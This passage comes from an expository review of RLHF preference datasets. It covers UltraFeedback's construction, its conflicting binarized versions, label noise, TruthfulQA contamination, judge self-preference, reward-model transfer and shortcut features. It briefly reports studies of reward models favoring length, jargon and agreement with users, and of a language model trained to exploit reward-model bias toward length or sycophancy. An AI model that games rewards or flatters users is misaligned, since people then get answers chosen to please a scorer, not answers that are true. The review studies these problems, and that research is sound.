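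A researcher can also mistake a peculiarity of the dataset for a fact about people. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which Oprea and Bâra took as a sign of how hard human preferences are to learn. Preferences are surely hard to learn, but the low scores may also reflect this dataset, whose workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only 63% of the time. Scores rose to as much as 0.84 when Oprea and Bâra gave the models four extra pieces of information, including whether a response looked like a refusal. That may have helped partly because workers so often preferred non-answers in the harmless part. Separate scores for the helpful and harmless parts would help show whether this was the reason.

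## How was UltraFeedback made, and which errors does it pass on?

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores for about 256,000 responses, which researchers have turned into preference pairs in several ways. Two well-known versions have different winners for about half of the prompts, so "trained on UltraFeedback" does not specify which preference pairs a model was trained on. General-purpose reward models disagree with roughly a quarter of the labels. The original prompts also included every question from TruthfulQA, a test that researchers then used to evaluate models trained on the dataset. When GPT-4 is the judge in tests, it may also favor models trained on its own labels, although the experiment closest to testing this found only a small effect.

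### From prompts to scores

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six existing sources. They sampled about 20,000 from ShareGPT, 10,000 from UltraChat (conversations generated by GPT-3.5) and 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, a set of complex instructions. They also included all of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024) reports that this part has 817 questions. The remaining 23,000 or so came from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises.

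For each prompt, Cui's team randomly chose four models from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B. It included several sizes of the same model so that similar writing styles would appear at different levels of quality. Otherwise, a reward model might have learned to recognize the best model's style rather than the quality of an answer.

The researchers also added an instruction to each request, such as a reminder to be truthful, to make the responses more varied. A binarized pair normally contains only the prompt and two responses, so the preference between them may partly reflect different instructions that the model in training never receives.

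GPT-4 then assessed the responses in two separate steps:

- **Aspect scores.** GPT-4 received all four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty meant expressing the right amount of uncertainty. GPT-4 had written standards for every score and had to give reasons.
- **Overall score.** GPT-4 received one response at a time, wrote a critique suggesting improvements, and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

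Cui and colleagues compared the overall scores with the averaged aspect scores by training a reward model on each, mixed with the same human-labelled data. On the WebGPT comparisons, the model trained on averaged aspect scores was right 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. On three other test sets, the two were within a percentage point of each other. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 applied steadier standards when it could compare the four responses.

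GPT-4 sometimes scored its own writing. If every model in the pool was equally likely to be chosen, GPT-4 wrote one of the responses to about 24% of the prompts. OpenAI's models received the highest average scores on all four aspects. They were probably the best models in the pool, but we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4 also favored its own style.

### One prompt, six possible pairs

Binarization can turn the same scores into different pairs. Take the first section's question about hard-boiled eggs, with A as the short, correct answer and B as the one that recommends a month. Suppose that C is a longer answer with storage tips and one small mistake, and D just reads "About a week." The scores below are invented:

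| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 | 6 |

C has the highest overall score, but A has the highest mean. The rejected response can be either the lowest-scored one or a random choice from the other three:

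| Score used | Rejected response | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Random | C over A, C over B, or C over D |
| Overall | Lowest | C over B |
| Mean | Random | A over B, A over C, or A over D |
| Mean | Lowest | A over B |

One model might therefore learn that C is better than A, while another learns the opposite from the same four responses. If both versions pick the rejected response at random, the chance of this reversal is one in nine for this prompt.

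Rejecting the lowest-scored response gives a clear contrast. "A over B" trains a model not to invent storage times, while "A over C" is close to a tie, since a difference of 0.25 in the mean is a single point on one aspect. Tunstall and colleagues still chose the rejected response at random for Zephyr, to add variety and make the training task harder. The choice of score probably matters more, because it determines the chosen response, which Pan and colleagues found to be more important than the rejected one.

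### The versions in circulation

Tunstall and colleagues write that for the Zephyr version they took the response with the "highest mean score" as chosen. Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, reports that they used the overall score instead, as do Sun and colleagues and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). Argilla is almost certainly right. When it made its own version using the mean of the aspect scores, the chosen response differed from the Zephyr version's in about 50% of cases. If the Zephyr version had already used that mean, the two could have differed only where responses tied.

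Argilla switched to the mean because it had found an error in the overall scores. Its staff sorted the Zephyr data by the score of the chosen response and noticed that some responses with a perfect 10 had scathing critiques. They narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples and reported it to UltraFeedback's makers. A response with a 10 is nearly always chosen, so each of these errors could teach a model to imitate one of the worst responses available.

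But 2,000 errors could affect at most about 3% of prompts, so they explain little of the 50% change. Most of it must come from ties and from real differences between GPT-4's two sets of scores. If the two scores were unrelated, they would pick different winners 75% of the time, so a rate of 50% is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Argilla tested its version by training a model called Notus with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of about one point. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. Perhaps many of the changed choices were between equally good responses, or these tests are too coarse to detect the improvement. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says that the Zephyr team ran an extra experiment to check the new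 method.

Other researchers keep only the prompts, so none of GPT-4's original judgments remain. Sun and colleagues sampled two new responses to each prompt and labelled them with PairRM, a small model that compares answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests different ways of selecting new response pairs, which another language model then scores on the same four aspects.

| Version | Responses | Source of the label |
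|---|---|---|
| Original | Four per prompt, from 17 models | None, since it supplies scores instead of pairs |
| Zephyr | Two of the original four | GPT-4's overall score |
| Argilla | Two of the original four | Mean of GPT-4's aspect scores |
| RLHFlow | All pairs of the original four, except ties | GPT-4's scores |
| Sun and colleagues | Two new ones per prompt | PairRM |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Newly generated pairs | A different language model |

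Even researchers who start from the Zephyr version may train on different parts of it. Afzali and colleagues removed examples longer than 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* set aside a fifth of the training pairs for validation.

### How often are the labels wrong?

Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses and checked their verdicts against GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority 68.6% of the time. Because ties were allowed, random answers would agree only 33% of the time. The students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as another student did.

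Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the other 300 came from three test sets, so the figures also don't directly measure the dataset's accuracy. GPT-4 did worse on some kinds of question. For reasoning tasks, an expert worked out the correct answers, which closely matched the students' verdicts but not GPT-4's. UltraFeedback has many reasoning prompts, and its labels may be less reliable on them.

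The dataset's size gives a rough idea of how often GPT-4 gave two responses the same mean score. Six pairs per prompt would make about 383,800 in total, but Cui and colleagues obtained only 340,025 from the mean scores. If all the missing pairs were exact ties, they made up about 11% of the total, and near-ties like A and C would add to the number of doubtful labels.

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in UltraFeedback and three other datasets against a reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of them. They call the model independent, but it came from Dong and colleagues, whose training mixture relied heavily on UltraFeedback, so the agreement may be too high.

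*Helpful or Safe?* avoids this problem with a Skywork reward model that had not trained on UltraFeedback. On 500 random pairs, it agreed with 73.0% of the labels. A second general-purpose model agreed with 74.6%. This does not mean that 27% of the labels are wrong, because the reward models make mistakes too. Suppose that the labels and the Skywork model are equally accurate, with probability $a$ of being right, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

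$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73, \qquad a \approx 0.84$$

On these assumptions, about 16% of labels are wrong. The true figure would be higher if GPT-4 and the reward model shared some biases, such as favoring long answers, and lower if the reward model was less accurate than the labels.

*Helpful or Safe?* also reports that a scorer trained for safety agreed with only 45.2% of the labels, slightly below chance, and interprets this as a sign that the labels favor helpfulness over safety. However, Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related conversations, so a safety scorer would have little to judge on most prompts, and agreement near 50% would be unsurprising. The result is weak evidence that the labels conflict with safety, but stronger evidence that UltraFeedback should not be used to teach it.

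Label errors also complicate research on label noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a training method for data with wrong labels and tests it on the Zephyr version after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0% to 30% of pairs. If 16% of the labels were already wrong, the actual error rate would range from 16% to about 36%. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all trained on the same pairs, but it includes no test on clean data.

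*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also checked the score gaps that binarization discards, by showing GPT-4.1 two preference pairs at a time and asking which preference was stronger. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1's answers matched UltraFeedback's score gaps 75.4% of the time. Some of this agreement may reflect shared biases, since GPT-4.1 is a successor to GPT-4, but the gaps are clearly not random.

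### The overlap with TruthfulQA

Cui and colleagues disclosed that they had used all of TruthfulQA's questions as prompts. They searched the dataset for runs of 13 words that also appeared in three other test sets, and removed 48 prompts. They had not checked most other tests, so they advised researchers to look for overlaps before using the data.

Tunstall and colleagues missed the overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, and reported a TruthfulQA score of 57.4 for Zephyr, the highest among the models of its size that they compared. Ivison, Wang and colleagues noticed it while developing Tülu 2 at the Allen Institute for AI. In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), they left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that involved a model trained on UltraFeedback. Argilla learned of the overlap only after training Notus, and added a warning that the scores of both Notus and Zephyr were probably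 inaccurate. Lambert writes that searching for eight-word sequences shared by training and test prompts reveals this overlap and similar ones in other datasets.

TruthfulQA also comes with reference answers, and Cui and colleagues chose it partly because these would help GPT-4 judge honesty. The labels therefore probably favor responses that agree with the test's own answers. However, Tunstall's team used a leaderboard with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so a model could not simply repeat a response from training.

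It is unclear how much the overlap raises scores. In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, training on UltraFeedback raised a Llama model's TruthfulQA score by 3.4 points and a Qwen model's by 2.3. But a dataset of only programming tasks raised the Llama model's score by 9.3 points, so a higher score does not prove that a model has learned the answers. Notus and Zephyr were both trained on the questions, but Notus scored three points lower, so the choice of labels can matter too. A direct test would be to train the same model with the 817 prompts and again with other prompts in their place, keeping the amount of data equal.

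*TruthfulQA contamination*, a question YodelJudo posted on a model's Hugging Face page, names two cleaned versions, one from the Allen Institute and one from Argilla. The Zephyr version may also have changed. Recent papers give it 61,135 training pairs and about 2,000 test pairs, in total roughly 830 fewer than the original number of prompts. That difference is close to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, so someone has probably removed them. If so, the date of download determines whether a model trained on "the Zephyr version" has a contaminated TruthfulQA score.

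### When the labeller is also the examiner

GPT-4 both labeled Zephyr's training data and judged the model. In 2023, Interconnects described this as possibly "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". A model could score well by matching GPT-4's preferences for length, tone or layout, even if people did not find its answers more useful.

The results for Tülu 2 fit this concern. Ivison and colleagues trained three sizes of the model on UltraFeedback with DPO. The table shows how many points each score changed:

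| Test | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| Questions in many languages (TydiQA) | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |

The only large gains were on a test that GPT-4 judged. This could have happened without biased judging, because preference training mainly changes how a model presents its answers, and a multiple-choice knowledge test cannot measure that. GPT-4 also judged MT-Bench, where the 7B model's score fell slightly, from 6.30 to 6.27.

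Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, called a student, to imitate each set of responses. Each of the three larger models then judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a harder test, Arena-Hard.

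Their leakage score measures how much better students do when the judge is the model they learned from. For students $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_a - \bar{w}_a}{\bar{w}_a} + \frac{w_b - \bar{w}_b}{\bar{w}_b}\right]$$

where $w_a$ is student $a$'s win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and $\bar{w}_a$ is its average win rate under the two teachers. If two evenly matched students each won 62% of comparisons under their own teacher and 38% under the other's, the leakage score would be 24%.

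The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the measured bias depends heavily on which judges are compared. A score near zero doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the measure only compares two judges with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama both rated answers with bullet points too highly, the score would not show that shared bias.

These students had copied whole responses, whereas UltraFeedback mostly passes on GPT-4's choices between other models' responses. In a test closer to UltraFeedback's method, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini pick the better of two responses to each prompt, and trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, which is equivalent to a student winning about 53% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 47% of those judged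 by the other. A bias of that size could change which of two similar methods scores higher, but it could not produce Tülu 2's gains on AlpacaEval. The evidence is thin, since this test used one student model and one pair of judges.

Bias was also weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For students that had copied responses, leakage was 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they were older relatives, such as GPT-3.5. Much of the effect came from the answers' distinctive style. When Li's team had another model rewrite the answers to remove it, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

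Cui and colleagues had already compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of other judges when testing their own chatbot, UltraLM. Its average win rate over three tests was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 64.3% with people and 76.1% with Claude 3, an unrelated model from Anthropic. The gap between GPT-4 and people was much larger on one of the tests, where GPT-4 gave the chatbot a win rate of 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%.

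### What the dataset offers in return

UltraFeedback covers a wider range of tasks than earlier preference datasets, and its responses average 305 tokens, compared with 95 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. At two minutes per response, collecting the same judgments from people would have taken about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The written critiques are also useful, because Argilla used them to discover that some of the scores were wrong.

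Models also improved after training with UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues used a reward model to train UltraLM, and its average win rate over three tests rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. UltraFeedback accounts for only part of that gain, since it supplied just 45% of the reward model's pairs. GPT-4 judged the tests, so its preferences may also have contributed. They cannot explain gains on tests that need no judge, but those gains were smaller. UltraLM's average on nine such tests rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. Djuhera and colleagues trained two other models on UltraFeedback alone, and their averages over 14 such tests, including TruthfulQA, rose by 1.3 and 1.8 points.

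## Does a reward model trained on one dataset work on others?

A reward model trained on one preference dataset usually predicts the choices in another better than chance, but less accurately than a model trained on that other dataset. Adding training data from the first source often doesn't close the gap. Important causes include training pairs that don't vary in the ways the test pairs do, superficial features that happened to accompany the chosen responses in training, and judges who wanted different things in the two datasets. Random labelling mistakes explain little of the gap.

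### Four datasets, four models

In an early controlled comparison, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from language models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At the largest size they used both Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, which has separate categories for chat, reasoning and safety.

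No dataset was best at everything. UltraFeedback led on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety, whatever the size of the training sample. The Arena votes did not lead consistently in any category. HH-RLHF's lead on reasoning means less than the other two leads, because most of the models were too weak at reasoning to compare properly.

More training data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF rose by between 2.4% and 4.7% with each doubling, the largest gain among the four datasets. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one category, which Shen and colleagues don't name, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The category is almost certainly safety. It can't be reasoning, because HH-RLHF led there at every size.

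That result is surprising, because about a quarter of HH-RLHF is about harmlessness. It may be because most of HH-RLHF's pairs favor the more helpful response, so a larger sample mainly adds examples of doing what the user asks. Another possible reason is that the starting model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had already trained on some of HH-RLHF and had less left to learn from it. That is less likely, because PKU-SafeRLHF's advantage was even larger with the two smallest models, which had not trained on HH-RLHF before.

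As the first section mentioned, reward models trained on UltraFeedback stayed accurate when Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a share $p$ of judges prefer A to B before the swap. The share of labels favoring A becomes

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the new share is 0.66. The new share is above one half whenever $p$ is, so the order remains correct, but the evidence for it is weaker and the model's predictions become less confident.

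Weaker evidence lowers accuracy more when the labels were already uncertain. After the same swap, Llama-2-7B kept 95% of its best accuracy on the Arena votes, but only 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 79% on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy on HH-RLHF was 70%, keeping 79% of that would leave 55%, barely better than guessing. Predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF also moved towards one half sooner, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset's labels were noisier from the start.

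HH-RLHF has many more pairs of near-identical responses than UltraFeedback, probably because its responses came from closely related models. In their last experiment, Shen and colleagues compared training on pairs of dissimilar responses with training on a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. Either larger models can learn from subtle differences, or the small program that measured similarity did not detect the differences that matter.

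### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues offer a more general account of when training on one set of pairs gives accurate predictions on another. They say the accuracy depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity.

The margin between two responses is the difference between their true rewards. A reward model ranks the pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. For example, an error of 0.5 can reverse the order when the margin is 0.2, but not when it is 2.

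Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that the test needs. Suppose that four answers to the egg question appear in the training data, but judges only ever compared A with B and C with D. They found A better than B by 1, and C better than D by 1. Both of these sets of scores fit perfectly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores $f$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
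| Scores $g$ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

They disagree about whether A is better than C. A few comparisons of B with C would settle it, but even a million more comparisons of the same two kinds would not.

The formal definition looks for the pair of scoring functions that the training data is worst at telling apart:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}$$

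Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between $f$'s scores for the two responses in a training pair. The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ differ on training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they differ on test responses to the same prompt. "Inf" means the smallest value that any $f$ and $g$ can produce. In the egg example the numerator is 0 and the denominator is not, so $\lambda = 0$.

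A reward model can compare responses that no judge compared, because responses share features such as politeness or level of detail. But if both responses in every training pair were equally polite, no number of pairs would reveal how much judges value politeness.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower limit on accuracy. If $\Delta^*$ is the true margin of a test pair, then with high probability, for every threshold $k > 0$,

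$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\lambda}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second term limits how often the model's estimate of a margin is wrong by more than $k$. $D$ is a constant, and $C_n$ shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the formula may guarantee little even for a large dataset, which is one possible reason more data did not help Shen's models on RewardBench. The formula assumes that the reward model can represent the true rewards.

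To try the theory on real data, Pukdee and colleagues measured both quantities for the four reward models described in the first section, which they tested on UltraFeedback:

| Trained on | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

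SHP, which contains Reddit answers on many subjects, has the highest connectivity and does best of the three outside datasets despite its small margins. But HH-RLHF's accuracy is no better than PKU-SafeRLHF's, even though its margin is slightly larger and its connectivity is almost four times as high. Margin and connectivity therefore cannot reliably rank datasets, although this result doesn't refute the theory, since the formula gives only a minimum.

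Pukdee and colleagues say both datasets have low connectivity because they emphasize safety. That explanation fits PKU-SafeRLHF better than HH-RLHF, which is mostly about helpfulness. The test is also limited because a Skywork reward model supplied the correct answers and the models in the table were simple, adjusting only a final layer on top of Llama-3.1-8B. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of two quantities.

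### How a tendency becomes a shortcut

Random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, but the effect of a superficial feature that regularly accompanies the chosen response does not. *DynaCF* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that predict the label in the training data but do not match the intended task. Common shortcuts include length, formatting and confident wording.

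A correlation between reward and length can reflect real differences in quality. The chosen response is the longer one in 56% of UltraFeedback pairs, according to Le and colleagues, and some of those responses are better because they contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this point, citing evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words add content. In the egg example, "refrigerate them within two hours of boiling" makes response A both longer and better. The correlation is a shortcut when the model rewards length itself, so that padding would raise the score just as much.

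The Bradley-Terry formula can turn a mild human tendency into something close to a rule. Suppose that when only one of two responses uses a list, judges choose it 65.5% of the time, and that nothing else about the responses predicts the choice. The reward model then fits the data best by giving lists a bonus of

$$\log\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

If judges prefer the response with a list in two-thirds of cases, a reward model can match that probability by giving lists a higher score. But then, when two responses are otherwise equal, the one with the list always scores higher. Training a language model to maximize that score encourages it to use lists everywhere, including in the third of cases where people preferred prose.

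The 65.5% figure comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). They studied four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's collection, which combines several datasets. They looked for five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one, adding the feature and changing as little else as possible. For example, a specific claim that exercise reduces visceral fat became several general claims about weight and health. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

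The reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of comparisons on average, and in more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked them too. On average, people slightly disliked the five features. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

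Training data explains part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had any. By the calculation above, that justifies a bonus of only 0.18, yet jargon produced some of the worst disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances. Some of the gap may come from the test itself, because jargon is more obvious to a human judge when it is the main difference between an answer and its rewrite than it is in ordinary data.

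To correct this, they added training pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, so penalizing it overcorrected them. Shortcuts may also be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a language model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or sycophancy also showed more of the other.

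### Recognizing the dataset instead of the quality

Some shortcuts depend on how a particular dataset was built. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for these shortcuts in two datasets of human choices. PRISM has conversations, many on contentious subjects, between about 1,400 people and 21 models. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four responses that one model wrote to reflect different values.

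For each collection, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model 25 times on different random subsets of users. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. They measured memorization of a pair as the average probability the model gave to the chosen response when it had trained on the pair, minus the average when it had not. If those averages are 90% and 40%, the memorization score is 0.5.

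In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of the scores was which models wrote the two responses. The reward model learned to associate certain models' styles with winning, and it had to memorize the pairs in which a usually unpopular model won. In Community Alignment, the reward model did notably worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a later recruitment wave, and they did not differ from other users in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed.

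Both clues can raise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but neither would help on a dataset with other models and other users. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend testing on users or models left out of training entirely. UltraFeedback's makers had anticipated part of this problem when they included several sizes of the same model.

The study also found that the reward models tended to predict that users would prefer longer and more compliant responses. They predicted unseen pairs well when users did prefer such responses, but had to memorize the exceptions, such as a one-word answer or a refusal that a user had preferred. On a new dataset with many such exceptions, a model like this would still predict that the longer or more compliant response wins, and be wrong. These findings are associations rather than proven causes. The main experiments used a model with only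 1 billion parameters, although a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

Sycophancy needs separate treatment because agreeing with the user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to assess whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how the chosen response compared with the alternative in three datasets. The gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more with the user's claim minus the share in which it agreed less.

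| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

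The gap looks smaller in Community Alignment partly because ties are so common there, as expected when a single model writes all the responses. Excluding ties, always picking the more agreeable response would be right 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which is barely better than chance.

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers rewarded agreement with the user mainly when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, visitors rewarded it even more strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may come from the annotators' roles, because Arena visitors pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment asked people to judge with values in mind.

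These figures are evidence against the simple explanation that people like flattery and so teach it to models. However, they describe the datasets, not the reward models trained on them. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, people could have good reason to prefer answers that agree, but a reward model trained on those preferences could still learn to favor agreement even when a claim is wrong. Similarly, in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of sycophancy, reward models picked the flattering answer about as often as people did, but frequently for different questions.

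### Opposite preferences, shared preferences

Even a reward model free of shortcuts would transfer poorly between two datasets whose judges had opposite preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for such conflicts without deciding in advance which features to look for. They first trained a small network on each dataset to represent every pair of responses by a few features on which the two differed. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

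Many preferences changed direction between datasets:

- **Refusals.** Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points in Chatbot Arena, the largest effect they found there. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points.
- **Jokes.** Flippant jokes helped on Reddit (the source of SHP) and in Chatbot Arena, but hurt in HH-RLHF.
- **Criticism.** Reddit users favored responses that stressed harms and drawbacks. Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

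A preference can also depend on which prompts a dataset happens to contain. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on this data could easily learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

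Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), however, argue in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that a small set of common preferences explains most choices. They asked GPT-4o why the user might have preferred the winning response in each of 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. They then grouped the 4,469 different reasons it gave into broader categories, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. When 50 people reviewed a sample of the votes, they chose "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time.

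A reward model should transfer fairly well if people everywhere value clarity and accuracy, but the study covers a single dataset, so it can't show that judges elsewhere share these preferences. GPT-4o was also given the winning response, and "clarity" is an easy explanation for almost any choice. Most importantly, judges who share a list of categories may still prioritize them differently. The list includes both thoroughness and conciseness, which often conflict, and humor, which could count for a response in one dataset and against it in another. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that priorities varied even by topic, with humor mattering in the arts but hardly at all in computer science.

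Movva's team also found that judges in every dataset they examined tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Chatbot Arena-style votes with PRISM and MultiPref, a newer human-labelled dataset, and found that most personality traits had a similar influence in all three. The exceptions were politeness and avoiding harm, which the Arena votes did not favor.

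A core of shared preferences with disagreement around it would explain why reward models transfer only partly. It also fits the results in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), where accuracy on HH-RLHF ranged from 56.5% to 72.5% depending on which of three datasets the training pairs came from. Even the lowest figure is above chance, though not by much.

Conflicting preferences are a particular problem when datasets are mixed. The RLHFlow mixture, for example, combines SHP, whose judges liked jokes, with HH-RLHF, whose judges did not. The reward model receives no label for which dataset a pair came from. It may average the two preferences, or it may use the prompt to predict which one applies, as Bai and colleagues suspected their own reward models did.

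Developers can sometimes fix a conflict without discarding a dataset. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and tested its safety on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. It scored 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%, so it tended to rate unsafe responses above safe ones. They swapped the labels on the 1,000 training pairs where the preference against refusals was most relevant. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

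## Do comparisons between training methods hold when the dataset changes?

A training method that beats another on one preference dataset may lose to it on a different one. In the clearest test so far, DPO beat a variant called IPO by about 4 points on one set of preference pairs and lost by about 10 points on another set with the same prompts. Few researchers have run tests like this. More researchers have varied the dataset and the method separately, and in most of their experiments the choice of dataset mattered more.

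Suppose a paper reports that method A beats method B on UltraFeedback. Its authors have measured two combinations of a method and a dataset. The score of method $m$ on dataset $d$ has several parts:

$$S_{m,d} = \mu + a_m + b_d + c_{m,d} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better than average the method does across all datasets, and $b_d$ is how much better than average the dataset does across all methods. The interaction $c_{m,d}$ is the extra gain or loss from that particular combination, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation between training runs. A's advantage over B on dataset $d$ is then

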